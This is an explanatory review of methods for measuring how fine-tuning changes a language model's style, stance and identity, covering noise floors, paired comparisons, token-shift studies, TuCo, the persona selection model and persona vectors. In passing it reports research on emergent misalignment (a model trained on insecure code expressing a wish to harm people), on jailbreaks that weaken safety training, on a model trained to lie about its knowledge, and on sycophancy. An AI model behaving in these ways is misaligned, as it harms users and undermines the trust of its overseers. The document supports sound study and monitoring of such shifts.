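# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a language model's style, and whether its identity changes with it

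## Baselines, perturbations and what identity means in a measurement

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude have a recognisable default way of answering, which includes the length and warmth of their answers, the opinions they express and how readily they refuse. Developers change that default deliberately, through further training or written instructions, and sometimes by accident while training the model for something else. To study such a change, researchers record the model's behaviour before and after it and compare the two. The comparison is difficult because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, a small change in a question can change the answer, and researchers can mistake a difference in wording for a difference in character.

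### From base model to chat model

Developers first pre-train a neural network on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) more accurately. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris, because developers have trained it further on requests paired with answers.

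Fine-tuning is any training that starts from an existing model's weights. After instruction tuning, developers commonly add a stage in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The developer places this text before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, with instructions such as "answer like a pirate". Researchers can also steer a model by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, ranks prompting lowest in effect and effort, steering next and training highest, and says that prompting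 works surprisingly well but is not stable.

A perturbation is a deliberate, specified change to the prompt, the conversation, the activations or the weights, made to see what stays the same. One way to perturb the conversation is prefill, which inserts text as if the model had already written it.

A model's answers vary even without a perturbation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one at random in proportion to those probabilities. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before sampling. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens and makes the text more predictable. The computation also adds variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports small random fluctuations in the token probabilities, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens and so change which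 one the software samples.

### Style, tone, stance, trait and persona

Style is an answer's word choice, grammar, length and formatting. Tone is the attitude towards the reader that style conveys, such as warmth or formality. Stance is what the model asserts, recommends, refuses or agrees with. This invented request illustrates the differences: "My brother still owes me £500 and wants to borrow £2,000 more. I can afford it. Should I lend it?"

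| | Stance: lend | Stance: do not lend |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm tone** | "It's kind of you to want to help him. Since you can afford it, I'd say yes, and agree a repayment date together." | "It's kind of you to want to help him, and refusing will be hard. I'd still say no until he has repaid the £500." |
| **Blunt tone** | "Lend it. Set a repayment date." | "Don't. He hasn't repaid the £500." |

The tone changes only down the columns, and the advice changes only along the rows. The warm answers are also longer, so any score that rises with length will be higher for them, whatever it is called.

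Style and content are seldom so easy to separate in real answers. To illustrate style, Lambert gives a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation. Both recommend practice and rest, but the blunt one advises going through the slides a few times, while the warm one advises a single quick run and choosing one or two main points, so the advice changes slightly along with the style. In his lecture, Lambert shows how versions of one model, fine-tuned to have different personalities, respond when asked where to buy steroids. He counts every reply as a refusal, whether sarcastic, caring or poetic. That is right for the stance on the request itself, but the sarcastic version also points to legal supplements, while the original model only declined. Whether the stance has changed therefore depends on how finely a researcher defines it.

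A trait is a tendency, such as caution or flattery, that is expected to appear across many situations, so a single answer cannot establish one. A persona is the character a model presents in its answers, and the default persona is the one it presents when it isn't told what role to play. To find a trait inside the network, some researchers average the activations over responses that show it, subtract the average over responses that do not, and call the resulting direction a persona vector.

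### Three senses of identity

Researchers use the word identity for at least three things, and a result about one of them settles little about the others.

Identity can mean provenance, or which model produced a given text. Studies of provenance train a classifier on the outputs of several models and count how often it identifies the right one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites work in which these classifiers are highly accurate, and notes that findings conflict on whether models can recognise their own text. High accuracy means that the texts carry traces of their source, but these might be a habit of opening with the same word and need not involve opinions or values.

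Identity can also mean what the model says it is. This is a form of self-report, which covers all of a model's answers to questions about itself, including personality questionnaires. In the simplest studies, researchers ask a model for its name, as they did with several chat models for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o answered with perfect consistency through its web interface, while Google's gemini-2.0-flash never gave its own model name and typically said only that Google had trained it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) defines a self-conception as the model's representation of what its "I" refers to, and its judgements about whether that thing persists under specified operations. The "I" might be the weights, a single running instance, or the whole family of checkpoints, fine-tunes and successors. A model that identifies with its family could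 consistently claim to survive a fine-tuning that a model identifying with its weights would describe as its end.

Researchers can also measure how stable a model's self-description is. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines consistency as how similar in meaning a model's answers to the same identity question are across many independent runs. A model would score very well even if it gave the same wrong name every time.

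The remaining sense is behavioural identity, the part of a model's profile that stays the same under a stated set of perturbations. Studies that reword the questions, press the model to drop a role, prolong the conversation or compare a model before and after fine-tuning all measure this. Because the perturbations are part of the definition, a polite manner that survives rewording but not pressure is part of the model's behavioural identity only if the set leaves out pressure. Researchers must also decide how much change still counts as "the same". *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* makes that choice explicit for software agents built on language models. It defines an agent as keeping its identity if the distance between its current state and a reference state is within a chosen tolerance. Loosening the tolerance can therefore change the conclusion from lost identity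 to preserved identity, even though the measured distance is the same.

A model's identity can easily change in one sense and not in another. For example, a one-line system prompt can make a model claim a different name without changing its weights or most of its habits. A fine-tuned model may give quite different advice under the same name.

### How to build a baseline profile

A baseline profile is a record of how a reference model behaves on a fixed set of prompts before any changes. Building one requires deciding which prompts to use, which settings to hold constant, how many responses to draw for each prompt, and how to score them.

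Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made each of them openly in an experiment on whether harmful medical advice in the training data changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. One of his sets has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not require, and each question appears in six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts. He held the temperature at 0.7, drew two complete sets of answers from every model, and had a separate language model label each answer as aligned or not.

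That separate model is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. It produces a behaviour score, which is a number that a scoring function gives to one response for one property. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use scores from 0 to 1 and compare the whole distribution of scores across the prompts, since two models can have the same average but differ in their extremes.

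The second set of answers gives the noise floor, the difference measured between two runs of the same unchanged model. Across the 40 model configurations that Kaplan tested on self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a reported shift of 2 points on this test would mean very little. The differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another, so comparing a baseline from one server with a follow-up from another can show a change that training didn't cause.

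Each measure needs its own noise floor, because some measures vary more between runs than others. Lambert reproduces figures from the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, who ran 14 models three times on a range of standard tests. The average standard deviation was about nine times as large on the noisiest test (1.48) as on the steadiest (0.16).

Drawing more responses per prompt lowers the noise, up to a limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from re-answering the same question. With n independent questions and K answers to each, the formula is:

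variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ K) ÷ n

In his worked case, answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Paraphrases can't replace new questions either, because answers to six versions of one question resemble each other. Kaplan therefore counts 30 independent items in his set rather than 180.

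Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, because this in effect changes the model being studied. In one of his examples, it also triples the variance that comes from the questions, because a model that would have answered "true" 60% of the time now always answers "true".

Settings that look like technical details can determine the result. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model that can reason (write out intermediate steps) before it answers, using data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. The model's self-interest score stayed within about a point of the reference with reasoning switched on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with it off. A baseline therefore has to record whether reasoning was on before it can be used for comparison.

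Researchers also have to choose a reference model. Kaplan compared his harmful fine-tunes mainly with a model fine-tuned on correct advice, because fine-tuning changes behaviour even when the data are good. Training on correct medical advice lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If he had used the unmodified model as the reference, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful content.

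### Why comparisons must be paired

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses an exam analogy to explain pairing. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

A change in the wording of questions can raise a model's score, much as an easier exam paper raises a student's. In an invented example, a judge scores a model's warmth from 0 to 100. The model's mean score is 48 under one wording of the questions, 53 under a second and 57 under a third. Fine-tuning adds exactly 8 points under every wording, which gives 56, 61 and 65. The table shows the difference a researcher would report for each combination of wordings used before and after fine-tuning.

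| | Original, wording A (48) | Original, wording B (53) | Original, wording C (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned, wording A (56)** | **8** | 3 | −1 |
| **Fine-tuned, wording B (61)** | 13 | **8** | 4 |
| **Fine-tuned, wording C (65)** | 17 | 12 | **8** |

The measured change is 8 everywhere on the diagonal, where both models receive the same wording, but ranges from −1 to 17 off it. A researcher who changed the wording between the two measurements could therefore report that fine-tuning made the model slightly colder, or that it had twice its real effect. Collecting more responses per prompt would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

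Pairing also makes a measurement more sensitive. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so much of the variation between questions cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. Without pairing, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

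Real effects are seldom as uniform as the 8-point difference in the invented example. If fine-tuning added 14 points under one wording and 2 under another, the average would still be 8 but would describe neither, so a careful study reports the paired difference for each wording as well as the mean.

Even if the 8-point difference appears under every wording and is well above the noise floor, researchers disagree about what has changed. Some think fine-tuning alters a thin layer of style over knowledge and abilities fixed in pre-training. Others think it changes the model's character, so a shift in warmth may bring changes in other traits. More sceptical researchers think the profile is largely a product of the questions, and that other questions would have produced a different one. Still others prefer to test the difference statistically before developing a theory of what it means.

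## The view that fine-tuning changes a thin layer of style

A base model's training text includes encyclopaedias, forum arguments and customer-service replies, so the model can already write in many styles. Researchers who see fine-tuning as a thin layer of style think it mainly teaches the model to use one of these styles consistently. If they are right, training a model to sound warmer should not change its advice.

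### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the best-known version of the view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, and alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. In other words, the model learns which of the many kinds of text it can already produce are wanted.

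If fine-tuning changes only a thin layer of style, a small set of examples should be enough to make an assistant. The LIMA researchers tested this with only 1,000 prompts and responses. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the style of a helpful AI assistant. Fine-tuning on them worked well, although *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) calls this only indirect support. That seems fair, because the number of examples needed to cause a change is a poor guide to its size. A thousand examples might be enough to alter a model's opinions too.

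Researchers have since adapted base models by updating only a few of their weights, or by writing a good prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts both as support for the hypothesis, along with the results from small datasets. But it argues that these findings concern different things, and that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have never been precisely defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that aligning a model to some degree with superficial methods doesn't show how much of alignment is superficial.

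### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the models' token probabilities. They had the tuned model answer a question by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's candidates. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

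In this invented example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the tuned model answers "Great question! It is Canberra."

| Tuned model's token | Rank in the base model | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 60 | Shifted |
| question | 1 | Unshifted |
| ! | 3 | Marginal |
| It | 2 | Marginal |
| is | 1 | Unshifted |
| Canberra | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | 1 | Unshifted |

Four of the seven positions are unshifted, including the one that answers the question, so the base model evidently already had that fact. But "question" is unshifted only because the tuned model had supplied "Great". On its own, the base model would probably have written neither word. The method therefore counts the positions where the base model would depart from the tuned model's answer, not the share of that answer it would have written itself.

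Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2-Chat were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its first three. The other 7.8% counted as shifted, though the paper gives a slightly lower range of 5% to 7% for the three pairs. The shifted tokens included "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However" and the start of "Remember", which often introduces a closing reminder. Words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. The two models also became more alike as the answer went on, and soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

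A ranking hides changes in probability that leave the order intact. Suppose that the base model, asked whether to lend money to a brother, begins with "No" 55% of the time and "Yes" 45% of the time, and that fine-tuning changes this to 95% and 5%. "No" is the first choice in both models, so the position is unshifted, although the tuned model recommends the loan far less often. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses a measure that registers such changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

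JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(tuned ‖ M)

M is the average of the two models' probabilities, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all candidate tokens, of P × ln(P ÷ M). The result is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities and about 0.69 when they have no candidates in common. In the loan example it is about 0.12, just above the team's threshold of 0.1 for high divergence.

The team applied this measure to versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Some had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces what led to correct answers. SimpleRL, a conservative form of this training, left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged, and DAPO, a less restricted form, left more than 83%. Even where a trained model diverged strongly from the base model, its top-ranked token was among the base model's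 top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions and did so throughout the response. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the LIMA researchers used supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found few shifted tokens in two models with supervised fine-tuning, but they used a coarser measure and different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the difference between training methods means that a low count under one kind of training doesn't imply a low count under another.

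### Getting a tuned model's answers from a base model

If a base model can already write like an assistant, the right prompt should make it do so. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains a system prompt and as few as three example answers in an assistant's style. In their tests, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured how much of the gap such a prompt closes. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of answers to 434 questions about controversial topics on a scale from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 base model averaged 2.21 on its own and 4.00 with URIAL, against 4.78 for Llama 2 Chat, so the prompt closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness. It increased the average length of the base model's answers from 37 words to 203, but Llama 2 Chat's averaged 412.

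Lake and colleagues then tried to make base models imitate specific tuned models, using better-chosen examples and hints about the words the answer should contain. The base models' answers were as similar to the tuned models' answers as those were to each other. Lake and colleagues argue that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently evoke it, and by that standard the tuned models had gained very little. But the hints weaken this result, because they gave the base model information about the content of the answer it was supposed to reproduce. The experiment shows that the base model can write such an answer, not that it would produce the same content without the hints.

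### Counting grammar and rhetoric

Comparing tokens reveals little about the style of a whole text. Linguists measure style by counting features, and many use a set drawn up by Douglas Biber, which covers grammatical structures, rhetorical patterns and word choice. Software labels the grammar of each sentence and counts how often each feature occurs. The features include present participial clauses, as in "She left early, hoping to avoid the traffic", and nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Researchers can combine features that tend to occur together into a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is.

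*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used these features to compare human writing with text from six models. Each model received 500 words by a human author and wrote the next 500. Abbas (2025) summarises the results in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*. A classifier using 66 features correctly identified which of the seven sources had written a passage 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations one and a half to two times as often. The Llama base models were closer to human writing. The tuned models showed these patterns even though they were instructed to match the style, tone and diction of the original. In the research notes *llm style*, Reinhart describes the models' writing as denser and more academic, even when they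 are continuing fiction or a television script.

Other corpora show a similar pattern. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarises a benchmark in English and Czech on which base models generally matched human styles better than instruction-tuned ones, although the models differed in their habits and shared no single "AI language". The benchmark itself, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, used simply to continue a text, came very close to human style at a temperature of 1 but ranked second to last at a temperature of 0. Researchers who sample base and tuned models at different temperatures could easily mistake this effect of temperature for an effect of training.

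Newer models may be less varied as well as less human. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared two generations of models that wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles. Instead of Biber's features, they used a formal grammar that sorts every word and construction into detailed types, and calculated the diversity of those types with the Shannon index:

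H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of each type. A text with a single type scores 0, and one that uses four types equally often scores about 1.39. The newer, instruction-tuned models scored lower than the older base models for grammar, and lower still for types of word. The newspaper's writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the newer models also differed in size and training data, and received more detailed instructions.

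These counts leave little doubt that tuned models have a distinctive style. They can't show that nothing else has changed, because the frequency of participles doesn't measure what a model recommends. The counts also reflect more than style. Gude and colleagues attribute part of the fall in diversity to newer models avoiding names, dates and measurements, which gives readers less information as well as changing the grammar.

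### Splitting the computation with TuCo

Fine-tuning can also change a model's internal computation without changing the next token. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), short for Tuning Contribution, introduces a measure of this change. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total. At every layer, the method gives the fine-tuned model's running total to both the fine-tuned layer and the same layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, and the difference between the fine-tuned layer's output and the base layer's is the fine-tuning component. The two components always add up to the fine-tuned layer's output, so the split doesn't depend on a theory of what the layers do.

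To get one score for a prompt, they add up each component across all layers at the prompt's last token. If P is the total for pre-training and F the total for fine-tuning, then:

TuCo = ‖F‖ ÷ (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

The bars stand for size, which is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the list. If P has a size of 30 and F a size of 10, TuCo is 0.25. A researcher needs both models to calculate TuCo.

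To check TuCo, Nuti and colleagues compared its scores on chat prompts with its scores on extracts from web pages, which resemble pre-training text. The chats should score higher, and for eight of the nine models a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen extract at least 89% of the time. TuCo also fell under attacks that got models to ignore their safety training, which fits the view of fine-tuning as a layer that can weaken while the base model remains intact.

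TuCo measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution but, unlike a persona vector, not its direction. Nuti and colleagues scaled the fine-tuning component to between 75% and 125% of its normal size and gave the models 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality and political and religious views. In most models, agreement with Christian beliefs rose as the component grew. In Llama 2 13B, enlarging it by a quarter raised agreement by 24%. These answers are self-reports and may not match the advice a model gives its users, but scaling a component that carried only style should not have changed them.

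The internal measure can also detect changes that a comparison of tokens would not show. When Nuti and colleagues put more and more examples of refusals before a harmless question, the fine-tuning component kept growing after the model's next token had stopped changing.

### Why a few tokens can matter

The main weakness of the token evidence is that it counts every token equally. Suppose the base model ranks "Yes" first and "No" a close second as the answer to the question about the brother's loan, and the tuned model answers "No" and gives 40 words of reasons. Once "No" is in its context, the base model may well rank every token of those reasons first. The comparison would then find one marginal position and no shifted ones, although the tuned model's advice is the opposite of the base model's.

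Lin and colleagues' list of shifted tokens includes some with this kind of power, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "Instead", which they describe as preventing harmful or inaccurate answers. They also count safety disclaimers as stylistic. But whether a model refuses is a matter of stance, in the sense used here, so part of the evidence that tuning changes only style comes from classifying refusals as style.

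Lake and colleagues measured a change of stance directly. They had GPT-4 sort the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took a side, while Llama 2 Chat presented both sides much more often and was more consistent when asked again. They see this as a useful way of combining the base model's scattered answers into one. That may be right, but a user who asks whether something is true now gets a survey of opinion where the base model would have said "yes".

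*Sparse but Critical* contains the clearest test of how much a few tokens matter. In one experiment, the base model wrote answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the trained model chose the next token only where the two diverged strongly. Another experiment reversed the models' roles.

| Who wrote most of the answer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
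| Base model, with tokens from SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| Base model, with tokens from DAPO | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL, with tokens from the base model | 5.0% | 26% | under 9% |
| DAPO, with tokens from the base model | 10.1% | 45% | under 9% |

Swapping at most a tenth of the tokens could produce the whole gain from training or remove it. The base model's substitutes were mostly sensible words that a reader might have thought interchangeable with the originals. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a small difference early on can lead to a different solution. The experiment concerned mathematics, but the same mechanism operates when a model gives advice.

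Defenders of the view can reply that "thin" refers to how much training has to add, and that a small addition may have large effects. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) provides good evidence for this. A large base model wrote the answers, and a much smaller tuned model supplied the next word whenever the large model was uncertain, meaning that its most likely token had a probability below 30% or 40%, depending on the model family. The small model supplied about a tenth of the tokens. Over 11 standard tests, the Llama-2 base model with 70 billion weights averaged 33.8, the small tuned model 42.5, and the two together 57.9, slightly more than the 56.7 of the large model's own tuned version. With Gemma-2, the combination averaged 70.3 and the large tuned model 74.4.

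The small model can't have supplied the large one's knowledge, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the base model. This strongly supports the claim about knowledge and ability. But the combined models also handled safety-critical requests about as well as fully tuned ones, so the small model's tokens changed which requests they would comply with. On this reply, the layer can still be thin, but it contains more than style.

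### Reasoning training

The hypothesis is harder to defend for models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model with 32 billion weights write solutions, and checked at each position whether a smaller model's most likely token was the same. When they compared an ordinary instruction-tuned model with its base model, disagreement fell as the response went on and stayed low. Between the reasoning model and models without reasoning training, disagreement fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there even as the context grew. They conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction-following.

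The smaller models had only 1.5 billion weights, so some of the disagreement might come from size. But a reasoning model of the same size, trained on similar data, agreed closely with the large one from the start, which suggests that training matters more. The type of training may also explain why Li and colleagues found lasting differences where the Qwen team found so few. The large model Li and colleagues used had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions, and this kind of training changed many more positions in the Qwen team's comparison.

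The models still disagreed mostly on stylistic words, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and the disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences. In a chain of reasoning, though, "wait" can introduce a check that finds a mistake, so a habit of phrasing can also be part of an ability.

Fine-tuning can raise test scores or lower them substantially. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on raw programming-contest problems, and its average over six general reasoning tests fell from 58.9 to 45.1. When they rewrote the problems as everyday stories with worked reasoning, the average rose to 61.6. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the contest problems only taught the model an unsuitable way of answering and left its abilities intact. That claim is hard to disprove without an agreed definition of ability.

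## The view that fine-tuning changes a character

Changing a few tokens can reverse a model's advice. Counting the changed tokens also doesn't explain why fine-tuning often changes answers to unrelated questions in ways that are consistent with each other. Some researchers explain this consistency by treating the answers as those of a character, which fine-tuning alters. If they are right, a new tone can be a sign of a different character, whose opinions may also differ.

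### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view in detail and credits the idea to earlier writers. Its starting point is that predicting how a story continues requires some understanding of what its characters believe and want. In one example, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David gives her a lukewarm one.

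On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, based on real people, fiction and AI systems. Post-training, meaning all later training, elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines its personality, beliefs and goals. Users of a chat model are then mostly reading what the model predicts this Assistant would say.

Some of the evidence offered for this view is that chat models write like the people in their training text. For example, when a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Other evidence comes from a model that researchers fine-tuned on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training included no examples of Pangolin answering in German.

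Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis agree that most of an assistant's abilities come from pre-training, but they think fine-tuning selects a format rather than a character.

### What it predicts about tone and stance

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?", where x is the request and y is the answer. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For instance, models trained to use archaic names for birds have stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code leads it to express a wish to harm people.

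They don't discuss tone and stance directly, but the bird names are a similar case, because a change of vocabulary altered what the model asserted. The prediction for warmth depends on which warm characters the model learned about in pre-training. On a strict version of the view, fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. It multiplies each character's probability by the chance that the character would have written the training answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

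In this invented example, the Assistant might be a flatterer, a kind but frank friend, or a brisk expert. The flatterer and the friend would each write a warm answer 80% of the time, and the expert would do so 20% of the time. The flatterer would endorse a user's mistake 80% of the time, and the other two would each do so 20% of the time.

| | Before training | After a warm answer | After a warm answer that corrects the user |
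|---|---|---|---|
| **Flatterer** | 25% | 40% | 14% |
| **Frank friend** | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| **Brisk expert** | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| **Chance of endorsing a mistake** | 35% | 44% | 29% |

Training on a warm answer makes the model more likely to endorse mistakes, even though the answer contains no endorsement. If the answer also corrects the user, the model becomes less likely to endorse mistakes than it was before training. So the persona selection model implies that warmth training will change a model's stance if the most probable warm characters hold different opinions from the original Assistant. Such a change need not be towards agreement with the user.

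The effect of fine-tuning depends on the prompts as well as the answers. If researchers add an explicit request for insecure code to each training prompt, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. By the same reasoning, training on warm answers should change a model's opinions less if the prompts ask for warmth.

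The view that fine-tuning changes a character is hard to refute because researchers can almost always find a character that fits a result they already have. A fair test requires them to name the likely characters, and the opinions that go with them, before training.

### Doubts about how much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, every goal the system pursues belongs to this simulated character. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the character. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

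They illustrate switching with a model trained to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A baseline profile that recorded only the denials wouldn't show whether the character was lying or had changed.

One of their experiments counts against the strictest version, on which a chat model only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and had it complete the message. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Training the Assistant had therefore changed how the model completed the user's message,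 which the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

Marks and colleagues also report that post-training creates some new internal representations, though these were under 1% of the total in one study. They caution that representations left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is. They think the view could remain as useful as it is now or become much less useful as post-training grows.

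### How to calculate a persona vector

If fine-tuning selects a character, it should be possible to find the change inside the network. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for this in a 2025 paper called *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps, with some changes of their own:

1. Write two opposing prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite.
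2. Have the model answer the same questions under each prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses per trait.
3. Have an LLM judge score every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fall short on either.
4. Choose a layer of the network and average its activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses.
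5. Subtract the average for responses with the opposite trait (h⁻) from the average for responses with the trait (h⁺), which gives the persona vector, v = h⁺ − h⁻.

To see whether fine-tuning has moved a model along this direction, researchers give the same prompts to the model before and after training and project the difference in average activations onto the vector:

shift = (h after − h before) · v ÷ ‖v‖

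The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The vector's length, ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

This invented example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose that flattering responses average (5, 2) and frank ones (1, 5). The persona vector is then (4, −3), with a length of 5. If fine-tuning moves the model's average from (2, 4) to (4, 3), the difference is (2, −1) and the shift towards flattery is (8 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.2. A difference of (3, 4) is more than twice as large, but the shift towards flattery is (12 − 12) ÷ 5 = 0. A model can therefore change a lot without moving along the trait researchers are measuring.

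*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used these vectors to predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced, and controlled those changes by adding or subtracting the vectors.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested persona vectors using prompts instead of fine-tuning. It generated system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels of strength, and compared each level with the model's projection onto the persona vector. The projections rose roughly in line with the requested level for most traits, but the relationship was weak for hallucination, so the method's success with one trait doesn't guarantee that it will work for another.

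Trait vectors also overlap. Researchers measure this overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If the vectors for warmth and sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.5, a model that moved 2 units along warmth alone would also move 1 unit along sycophancy. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports correlations between personality traits such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing the vectors to be at right angles made steering much less effective. Two projections that rise together are therefore weak evidence that two separate traits have changed.

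### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

Researchers can also measure projections repeatedly during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a protocol with seven trait directions, each calculated from the model's activations before fine-tuning, using 150 that show the trait and 150 that show its opposite. At every saved checkpoint, the researchers project the model's average activation onto each direction and subtract the starting value. Typical activations are about 80 times larger in some models than in others, so the researchers divide the result by the size of the original average activation before comparing models.

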